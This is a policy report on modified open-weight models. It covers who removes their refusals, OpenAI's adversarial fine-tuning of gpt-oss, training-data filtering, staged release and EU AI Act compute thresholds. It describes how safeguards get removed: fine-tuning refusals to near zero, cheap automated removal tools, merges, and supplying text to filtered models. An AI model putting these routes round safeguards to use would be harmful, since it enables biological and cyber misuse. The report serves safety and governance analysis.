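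Someone who removes a model's refusals wants to know whether the removal worked and whether the model still functions, so the usual checks are a list of harmful questions, to get a refusal rate, and an ordinary exam-style benchmark. With the same graphics card, a hobbyist could also run the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on both the parent and the derivative to see whether the score had gone up. A rise would be a reason to ask for help, but a flat score would be only mildly reassuring, as with any knowledge test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that scores can look too high when a model has trained on similar questions.

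Refusal rates are also less reliable than they look. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models. Versions with the same training data and settings got different harmfulness scores when only the random starting point of training changed. A modifier who runs a single refusal test once therefore can't be sure that a small change in the result is meaningful.

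**Security and academic researchers** modify models to find out how refusals work, to repair them, or to imitate an attacker. An AI security executive told NPR that models without safeguards help with catching criminals and cybersecurity research, and an academic said that police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Researchers tend to test more than hobbyists do. The NICT pair ran 15 public benchmarks, totalling 12,538 questions, on harmful requests, cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability. These benchmarks thoroughly test a model's willingness to comply, but they include no biology assessment comparable to an expert's review of a laboratory plan.

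Biologists who fine-tune models of DNA or proteins have had even fewer ways to assess misuse risk. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found no evaluation framework for such models comparable to the early ones for language models, and proposed one. The framework tests how well a model handles genetic sequences from harmful domains, predicts the effects of mutations and predicts virulence (how severe a disease a pathogen causes). A computer can score all three tests, so a university group could run them on its own derivative without doing lab experiments.

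**Companies that adapt models for customers** mostly want the model to do a particular job, such as summarising medical notes, and they test whether it does. Many would not think of this work as changing a safeguard. But *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Screening the training data doesn't catch this, because the examples are harmless. The company has to test the finished model, which it can easily do by comparing refusals before and after fine-tuning.

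Other companies want the refusals removed. One commissioned a model with its refusals removed from a prolific producer, reported that it refused only 2.2% of the time, and published it. Redistributors then repackaged it 73 times. Lin and colleagues describe companies that released several series of models for offensive hacking and ran some of them in commercial web applications. These firms presumably know how well their models hack, since that is what customers pay for. They are easier to find than the owner of an anonymous account, and they could also hire outside attackers to judge the danger.

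**Criminals** may not need to modify models themselves, because somebody else has usually done it. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that mentioned modified models, and in some of them experienced users taught newcomers how to set up their own. The main uses were erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Criminals judge a model by whether the scam or malware works, and they keep the result private. A duty to assess misuse risk will not change that, so the case for one has to rest on how it affects the supply of modified models available to criminals.

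### What the documentation reports

A model on Hugging Face usually comes with a model card, a page where its maker describes it. If modifiers assessed misuse risk, users would expect to read about the assessments there.

Few model cards contain anything about risk. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 cards from July 2024 and found a section on risks or limitations in 14%. About 85% of those sections had no real content, and most of the empty ones were just the site's unfilled template. Makers had written something about risk on only 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total.

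Those figures cover all models, and derivatives probably do worse than their parents. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) compared parents and children across 1.86 million models. The parent's card was about twice as long on average, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text. The NICT researchers found that 147 of 2,688 derivatives of four small models (5%) had cards that mentioned a safety aim or measure, as did 324 of 3,353 derivatives (10%) of one model with 8 billion parameters. These counts overstate attention to safety, because they include cards announcing that the maker had removed the model's refusals.

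Even popular models often lack detailed safety documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 256 of the 500 most-downloaded models had documentation containing a term related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. But the safety sections often consisted of general warnings, with no account of what anyone had tested or how the model had failed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar pattern in a sample of 100 model cards, many of which mentioned safety evaluation but few of which described it in depth.

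A modifier may test a model without documenting the test. A hospital or software firm deciding whether to use the model then can't tell whether it was tested.

### What stands in the way

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends testing any model before release to see whether it can generate hazardous genetic sequences, predict virulence or help someone evade screening, and how it performs after hostile fine-tuning. Most of those who modify models could not run these tests, for several reasons.

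Hobbyists who modify models lack people who can judge the answers. A hobbyist with no training in virology would have trouble telling a correct answer from the kind of faulty advice models gave in the novice trial.

Independent modifiers also lack adequate tests. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for biological refusals, most leading AI companies keep their biosecurity evaluations private, while the public ones are often small or narrow. There are good reasons to keep them private, since hard questions about pathogens can themselves be hazardous and published questions end up in training data. *BioTIER* adds that there is little guidance on giving verified researchers controlled access. An independent modifier with a serious reason to test may therefore have no one to ask for access.

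Even when they have the tests, most modifiers lack an isolated network, secure storage or an approved laboratory in which to run them. They may also face legal risk, because attacking a system without its owner's permission is a crime in many countries, and in some places it can be illegal to keep a file of detailed weapons information. A large company has lawyers to arrange authorisation, but an individual working from home bears the risk personally.

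Modification has become so cheap that it widens the gap between the ability to modify a model and the ability to assess the result. Michigan Public reports that the automated removal tool can finish in a few minutes, and an AI security executive said that a laptop costing about $400 is enough. By contrast, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes worst-case tests for which the company trained its own dangerous versions using what it calls its "field-leading training stack".

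The gap is narrower in cybersecurity than in biology, because automated hacking tests are inexpensive to run and many security researchers already own suitable equipment. A competent security researcher could do a respectable partial assessment of a model fine-tuned for hacking, but few people who modify models could do the same for one trained on virology papers.

How many assessors would it take to do the job for everybody? Producers were publishing 338 original stripped models a month by early 2026. Assume, purely for illustration, that one misuse assessment takes one person a month. Then:

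338 models a month × 1 person-month each (assumed) = 338 full-time assessors

That many people would only keep up with new models. Assessing the 3,471 already in the census would take one person another 289 years. Keeping pace would take 78 assessors if each assessment took a week, and 1,014 if it took three months. These figures exclude ordinary fine-tunes. The single 8-billion-parameter model in the NICT study had nearly as many fine-tunes and adapters as there are stripped originals in the whole census.

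That figure overstates the need, because many of the 338 are small models and a good worst-case assessment of one parent would cover many of its stripped derivatives. Specialist fine-tunes need more individual attention, but there are far fewer of them. On the same assumption, assessing the 413 models that advertised offensive cybersecurity would take about 35 people a year, and probably fewer, because the 413 include compressed copies. Governments and companies could plausibly assemble a team that large. Assessors who understand both pathogens and language models would be harder to find.

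### Whether someone who cannot test has a duty to

Philosophers often hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. Most people who modify models can't assess biological or cyber misuse, so on this principle they have no duty to do so, and any such duty would fall only on those who can.

This reasoning seems right about the duty to assess, but it doesn't settle whether the modifier may publish. A chemist who can't afford a clinical trial has no duty to run one, and still must not sell the untested drug. In the same way, one may be obliged not to publish what one cannot test. The duty then takes the form "assess it or don't publish it", and anyone can meet it, because leaving a file on one's own computer takes no expertise. (The legal position is a separate matter, and depends partly on how much computing the modifier used.)

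Taken literally, however, the rule would stop almost everyone from releasing a fine-tuned model. It would block a model that writes product descriptions in Portuguese as well as one trained on virology papers. Unlike drugs, most fine-tunes give no reason to presume danger until a trial shows otherwise. The duty needs a triggering condition, and modifiers already know enough to apply a reasonable one. They know whether they set out to remove refusals and usually know whether they trained on hacking exercises or pathogen research, even if they couldn't measure the result.

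A modifier might also argue that withholding a model makes no difference when hundreds of similar ones appear every month. This is a fair point about the harm done by publishing another copy of a small, old model with its safeguards removed. The argument is weaker for a specialist fine-tune with no available equivalent.

The removal tool's developer makes a more political objection: keeping unrestricted models from the public while powerful organisations have them would entrench those organisations. A rule of "assess it or don't publish it" does favour whoever can pay for an assessment. A large company could test a hacking model and release it, while an equally careful individual without the money for testing could not. The rule would be less unfair if modifiers could get a test from someone else at a price they could afford, because they would then count as able to assess their models.

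A modifier who can't do a full assessment is still responsible for the easier parts. Anyone who can fine-tune a small model can run a public knowledge test on it and its parent, list the training data, and spend about a minute adding a note to the model card that nobody has assessed the model for misuse.

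## What the original developer can test before release

Most people who modify models can't test them for serious misuse, which is one reason to leave the job to the original developer, who has specialists and computing power that a hobbyist lacks. If a developer makes its own model as dangerous as it can and measures the result, that one measurement covers every derivative that is less dangerous, and nobody has to find hundreds of assessors a month. The developer is also the only party that can respond to an alarming result by keeping the weights private. In its 2025 overview, AISI said the two most important measures for an open release are probably removing dangerous material from the training data and having the model audited by testers who can modify it. Only the developer can arrange either of these before the weights are released.

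The original developer often relies on outside specialists to test for misuse risk. OpenAI wrote its long-form questions about biological attacks with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and brought in SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of new biotechnology, to run further tests. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes giving leading developers training data and lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out, which informed the design of several models. A smaller developer could buy the same help if it knew it needed it.

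Hiring experts doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a company that has spent millions of dollars on a model usually wants to release it. In *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, Hadley (2026) complains that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results.

One round of testing before release can replace tests of each derivative only to the extent that the testers come close to the worst that any modifier could do. Even for ordinary fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues say that trying every combination of data, training length and adjustment size would take a prohibitive amount of computing. Nobody yet knows which attacks a tester could safely skip. Most research on tampering has looked only at fine-tuning, although pruning and merging can weaken safeguards too. A developer's "worst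 case" is therefore the worst that one team found. That team will usually have far more money and skill than a hobbyist, so its result should still be a generous upper limit for most derivatives.

A developer can withhold only its own model. If several developers have models of similar ability, the least cautious one decides whether the capability becomes public. A developer that holds back loses users and may delay public access to the capability by only a few weeks. Withholding a model is more useful when it would be well ahead of other open models, because attackers would then have no substitute to download.

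### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the fullest public example of an upstream test. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This is a demanding standard, because such an attacker could spend roughly as much on changing the model as OpenAI spent on the original training run. OpenAI's model card lists that run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

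The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained two specialised versions, neither of which OpenAI released. They trained the biology version to answer expert questions, spot mistakes in laboratory protocols and do research with a web browser. They trained the cyber version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a program or decode a file to find hidden text.

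The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

Retraining made a large difference in biology, partly because the original model refused so many questions. The released model scored zero on the questions written with Gryphon Scientific because it wouldn't answer them, while the retrained version scored higher than human experts, whose baseline is about 20%. Testing only the released model would not have revealed this. However, the retrained model stayed below the experts at fixing faulty laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it for that task.

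The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and rarely write down, but did worse than o3 on the researchers' other biology tests. It was generally the strongest open model, though another came close on most tests. On SecureBio's own tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

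Retraining the model for cyber tasks achieved very little. On professional-level challenges, the cyber version scored slightly higher than the original, by a margin that chance could explain, and still scored below o3. None of the models completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Removing the original's refusals gained nothing because it had never refused a task in the cyber tests. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking and came from managing time badly, using tools poorly and giving up on promising approaches too early.

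More attempts would have helped somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching through published code on a private machine could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably couldn't.

### The release decision and the outside reviewers

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High level in either field, even after adversarial fine-tuning. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

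The second finding became easier to reach during the work. When SecureBio ran its tests, DeepSeek R1 was the strongest open model available for comparison. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out later, and in OpenAI's follow-up tests they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss in biology. These releases by two other companies lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss. Small increases in risk from successive releases can add up, so Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

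The comparison was also uneven because the researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the rival models. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it really was, which biased the results against OpenAI's conclusion. Other weaknesses favoured that conclusion. The training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools around the model were basic, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of it.

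Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI gave them an early draft, some unpublished details and an hour to question the researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as very urgent. It added training data on fixing protocols, wrote a new test based on procedures that aren't available online, replaced an outdated virology test and tried stronger tools around the model.

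These changes made the test harder for OpenAI to pass, which is good evidence that outside review was worthwhile. But the reviewers had only a draft and an hour of questions, which is too little to check an experiment of this size well. OpenAI also chose the reviewers and decided which advice to follow, and it did not carry out three urgent recommendations.

### Whether anyone has tested safeguard removal

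Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, wants every developer of a leading open model to try removing the model's safeguards before release and to publish the results. As of July 2026, Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test.

The gpt-oss study is a counterexample. OpenAI removed its own model's refusals, reported that hardly any were left and published this on the day of the release. But the study doesn't give Hadley everything requested in the article. It treats the removal as a preliminary step and doesn't measure the effort required, so a reader can't compare gpt-oss with a model whose safeguards might be harder to remove. It covers biology and hacking but not explosives or attack planning, two of Hadley's main concerns. It also reports on only one method of removal.

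Hadley's claim is close to correct as a description of the industry. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. Anthropic later stripped GLM-5.3 of its safeguards, but as a competitor and after the weights were public.

Testing only whether safeguards can be removed may not tell a developer much, because in current models they nearly always can be. The developer needs to know how dangerous the model is without them, and OpenAI based its decision on that question. A removal test would become more informative if developers found safeguards that took real effort to undo.

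### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Before training, developers can remove from their data the material that would be most useful for building a weapon, so that the model never learns it. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the model, where someone who modifies the model can recover it. If the knowledge is missing, that person has to find the material and train the model on it.

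*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how long this kind of ignorance lasts. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one). One model saw the full training data. For the others, the researchers first removed documents related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, a small language model then checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The keyword search alone removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The two-stage process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

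The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology, and about as well on general knowledge and reasoning. To simulate a hostile modifier, the researchers then trained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, whereas existing defences that developers add after the main training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

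Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly disabled the defences added after training. A company that adapts a filtered model for ordinary work is therefore unlikely to undo the filtering's protection by accident, though it can accidentally undo refusals.

The models were protected against 300 million tokens of further training, which is less than 0.1% of the amount used in their original training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which comes to $136 at an assumed $4 an hour per processor. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can do this much training could easily do more, but they think good data may be the real obstacle. The documents in their attack came from a public research project that had cost over $200,000, and were fairly harmless by design. An attacker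 would need experts to put together more harmful documents.

The experiment used small, deliberately undertrained models with no chat training and tested them mostly on multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows how well the result carries over to a model hundreds of times larger, which may be able to work out more from the text that remains.

Filtering had less encouraging results for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The company filtered the training data for hazardous material and cut several biological data sets roughly in half. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well in biology. Perhaps the remaining material was still plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter a great deal,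 and add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers rarely say how much they removed.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

The best-known recent attempt at filtering targeted hacking skills. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called its most capable open-weight model in the class of about 3 trillion parameters, and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber skills, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from both the model's training text and the simulated environments in which it practised. The company said it didn't want to release open weights that would push cyber capabilities past their current limit, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

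Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering with an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A version without the filtering scored 90.5% and the filtered version scored 81%, so filtering about doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

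Moonshot released a model that is much better at hacking than its last one, though not quite as good as it could have been. The company deserves some credit for reducing the model's hacking skill and publishing the scores. But the scores don't measure how quickly a modifier could restore the missing skill by training the model on hacking exercises, which is what matters most for derivatives. Moonshot compared two versions of its own model, and neither had gone through hostile retraining.

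Filtering may work less well for hacking than for biology, because exploiting software draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, while a model can be an excellent programmer without knowing how to grow a virus. The gpt-oss tests also suggest this, since the model fell short in cyber mostly because of its poor general ability to carry out long tasks. As developers improve that ability for ordinary customers, hacking skill is likely to improve too, whatever they leave out of the training data. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

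### What filtering cannot stop

Filtering training data doesn't prevent a model from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered questions about biological threats well. Many models now search the web, so people would normally use them with such passages available. The researchers point out that a person could find the same pages with an ordinary search engine, which limits the uplift. This is less reassuring when the answer is spread across many documents that the user needs help understanding and combining.

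One of the defences added after training stopped models from using supplied passages and worked well with filtering. But no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text.

Filtering also does little to make a model less willing to comply with harmful requests. A model needs specific facts to help with a pathogen, but not to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why other researchers have had disappointing results from filtering out toxic text, which has sometimes even made models easier to manipulate. A filtered model may therefore agree to help with a weapon but give poor advice, so its low refusal rate would overstate the danger.

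Biological sequence models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, are a harder case. Some developers have left the sequences of dangerous viruses out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge, and that models could partly infer what they had not seen from related sequences. According to Casper and colleagues, removing a whole field of science seems to give lasting protection, while removing a narrow topic within a field does not. Viruses follow much of the same biochemistry as everything else in the training data, so it is difficult to exclude knowledge of them while keeping the rest.

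The difficulty of gathering data also protects sequence models less than language models. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that attackers would struggle to assemble good text written by experts. Someone modifying a sequence model needs sequences, and biologists share many in public databases for good scientific reasons. The developer therefore can't assume that data it left out of training will stay out, and would have to test the model after someone has trained it on that data.

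### What leading developers disclose

Casper and colleagues reviewed what developers of popular open-weight models had written about safety measures of this kind. They selected the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released open-weight models in 2025, and read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most downloaded model family.

| Model family and developer | Harmful training data | Tests after tampering |
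|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Granite-3.3 (IBM) | A section | No mention |
| Nemotron-Nano (Nvidia), Phi-4 (Microsoft) | A paragraph | No mention |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), EXAONE-Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML), GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten reported training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or marking it so that investigators could trace its copies.

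The table records only what developers reported, so it may omit some of their work, and it doesn't measure quality. A paragraph on data may describe a thorough filter or a minimal one, and some of these paragraphs concern the later stages of training, where filtering probably does less to stop a modifier. Even so, the result is a problem for the upstream argument, because only one of the ten model families had a published worst-case test from the original developer that a modifier could rely on.

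The survey dates from October 2025, and some practices have since changed. Z.ai, which had reported nothing about GLM-4.5, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of security checks in 2026. Casper and colleagues also mention that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish separate filtering models for developers to run alongside their open models, though these help only if developers use them.

### Waiting before releasing the weights

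Z.ai's delay is an example of staged release, in which a developer lets some people use a model before anyone can download it. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3, which it offered as a service on 16 July 2026 before publishing the weights on 27 July, according to Hadley. It also left about twelve days between announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro and releasing the weights.

These gaps are valuable because they are the developer's last chance to change its mind. It can watch for misuse, fix the problems it finds and let outsiders test the model. British and American government testers published an assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. Early access can also give defenders a little time to prepare.

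Two weeks is a short time for this testing. Hadley thinks a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether a leading model's safeguards can be removed. OpenAI's study also involved building training data, training two specialised models and responding to reviewers, and two rivals released new models while it was under way. A developer that wants a proper worst-case test probably has to start it before the model is finished, as OpenAI did with a near-final version.

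How a developer uses the time before release matters more than how much time it has. Z.ai would have learned more about the misuse risk of derivatives by measuring what GLM-5.3 could do without its refusals than by strengthening those refusals.

### Why an upstream test expires

OpenAI's result describes what a skilled team could get out of gpt-oss-120b in the summer of 2025. People can now combine the same weights with things that weren't available then.

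**Better training data** can make an old test result too low. OpenAI trained its cyber version on 264 challenges. Someone modifying the model today can use newer and larger collections, or have a stronger model write more exercises. This may not work, though. Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a more capable OpenAI model, and it didn't improve. An older model seems to have limits that better training data won't remove.

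Better tools around the model are probably the greater threat to the gpt-oss result. The researchers used a simple set-up and noted that others had done better with software that keeps track of a long attack and divides parts of it among several copies of a model. The cyber version failed mostly because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily, which better software can partly fix without changing the weights. Better search tools can also make up for knowledge that a developer filtered out.

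Merges can add skills from models that didn't exist when the developer tested its model. The usual merging methods require models with the same internal structure, so the risk comes mainly from later derivatives of the same base model. For example, OpenAI could not have tested a merge of two gpt-oss derivatives that other people made after the release.

The essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* makes a related point about biology in its title. A safeguard that withstands today's attacks on a model's weights must also withstand every later attack, because nobody can update the copies people have already downloaded.

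Outdated results can also be harmless when attackers can get a stronger model. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 has since solved some of it. An attacker with a data centre would now choose a model like that over gpt-oss-120b, so an outdated cyber result for gpt-oss-120b matters less than it would have a year ago. Outdated results matter more for small models. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for Kimi K3, so people may go on modifying it for years.

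A developer's assessment will become outdated, but others can tell when it has if the developer publishes the date and the budget, kinds of training data and tools that the testers assumed. OpenAI published most of this for gpt-oss. Someone who later fine-tunes the model on 5,000 hacking exercises can see that OpenAI used 264, and that its result doesn't cover the new derivative.

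## When the law makes a modifier responsible

A modifier who finds that no earlier test covers their model usually has no legal duty to run one. The European Union's rule is the most detailed, but it leaves out nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model, merges it with others or removes its safeguards. California's legislature passed an explicit rule on derivatives in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The federal review that the United States set up in 2026 is voluntary and apparently doesn't cover open-weight models.

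### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes an existing model also becomes a provider. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, answered this question in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

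On the Commission's reading, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that is specific to the most advanced models. Because significance is hard to measure, the Commission offers an indicative criterion, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

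Developers don't always publish how much computation they used to train a model. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the figure uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the capabilities that bring systemic risk. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

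These rules do not cover models with a narrow purpose, however much computing power was used to train them. The Commission's examples include models that only play chess or predict the weather. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences would probably not be covered either. If so, this part of the Act would place no duties on its developer or on a modifier who retrained it on virus sequences.

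Many hobbyists may also escape responsibility, but for a different reason. A model is on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away. A person who removes a model's safeguards at home and shares the result for free may not meet that condition, but a company that publishes a free fine-tune to attract customers probably does. The company is still the provider if it uploads the model to somebody else's hosting platform.

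### Working the numbers

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute: six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, gives:

original training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

one-third threshold: 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

fine-tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP

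The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of 500,000. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so a modifier who retrains the whole model crosses the threshold only by using more than a third as much text as the original developer did. In this case, a third is 5 trillion tokens.

A modifier who didn't know the original model's training compute would use the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about seven times lower than the true one. The fixed thresholds are a third of 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP, so they are stricter than a third of the original's actual compute whenever the original exceeds the relevant level. Not knowing the compute therefore makes it slightly easier to become a provider, but the fine-tune would still be about 70,000 times too small.

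Even determined attempts to restore dangerous knowledge fall far below the one-third threshold. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The models had originally been trained on 550 billion tokens, so the attack would have needed roughly 600 times as much text to reach the threshold.

The compute used to remove a model's safeguards can be estimated from its cost. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that CAISI ranked first for cyber capability. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100 chip, that would buy 2,200 hours. The Commission's other estimation method multiplies chip time by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed achieved in practice, which the Commission puts at 50% in its examples. This gives about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/850 of the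 fixed threshold for a model with systemic risk and 1/8 of the threshold for other models. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would therefore not meet the compute test.

A well-funded attacker could meet the one-third compute threshold. OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the same method, and a third of those hours would cost about $1.4 million. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions. Few real modifiers resemble that attacker. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

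Merges are harder to classify. Averaging two sets of weights takes almost no computation, but the Commission's guidelines count the training compute of any combined weights towards the merged model's total. Merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for presumed systemic risk even though neither parent is. The guidelines don't make clear whether the second parent's training also counts towards the one-third threshold at which a modifier becomes responsible. If it does, merging two models trained with equal compute will always exceed that threshold; otherwise, hardly any merge will. Most merges combine derivatives of a single base model, and the guidelines don't explain whether to count the shared training once or twice.

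They also don't explain how to treat a chain of modifiers. If four people in turn each add computation equal to 10% of that used in the original training, their combined total exceeds a third, but no individual's share does.

### What a modifier above the threshold must do

A modifier who becomes a provider is responsible only for their modification. Their documentation can cover only their changes and the data they added. Their other obligations depend on the licence and on the original model.

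| Modified model | Main duties of the modifier |
|---|---|
| No systemic risk, released with a price or restrictions | Technical documents for the authorities and for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the added training data; a representative in the EU if the modifier is based elsewhere |
| No systemic risk, free and open-source | The copyright policy and the data summary |
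| Made from a model with systemic risk, under any licence | All of the duties in the first row, plus notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft |

To qualify as free and open-source, a model needs a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. Its weights, architecture and information on how to use it must be public, and nobody may charge for access. The licence can't ban commercial use, though it can include a proportionate ban on dangerous uses.

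The open-source exemption matters here because it removes the duty to document how the model was tested and what the evaluation found. Someone who spent millions of dollars turning an ordinary open model into a specialist in virology could release it under an open licence and would have to publish a summary of the training data but no test results. The exemption would not apply if the Commission designated the new model as having systemic risk, which it can do based on capabilities or impact even when a model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

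These rules oblige a modifier to do anything like a misuse assessment only when systemic risk is involved. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier crosses the threshold, the Commission presumes that the new model has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks and test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The modifier can contest the classification by arguing that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but not by pointing to safeguards, which the Commission treats as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that it is absent.

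The Commission imposes this duty because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This seems to imply that the original developer should foresee smaller changes, including most fine-tuning and safeguard removal, and account for them in its own assessment. However, the guidelines don't state this explicitly. They require the provider of a model with systemic risk to keep assessing it throughout its life, but treat changes made by others separately.

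A company can also become the provider while staying far below the one-third compute threshold. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release, and a company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A firm that fine-tunes a foreign model for European customers therefore has to check the release terms as well as how much compute it uses.

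### What is enforceable in late 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

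The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

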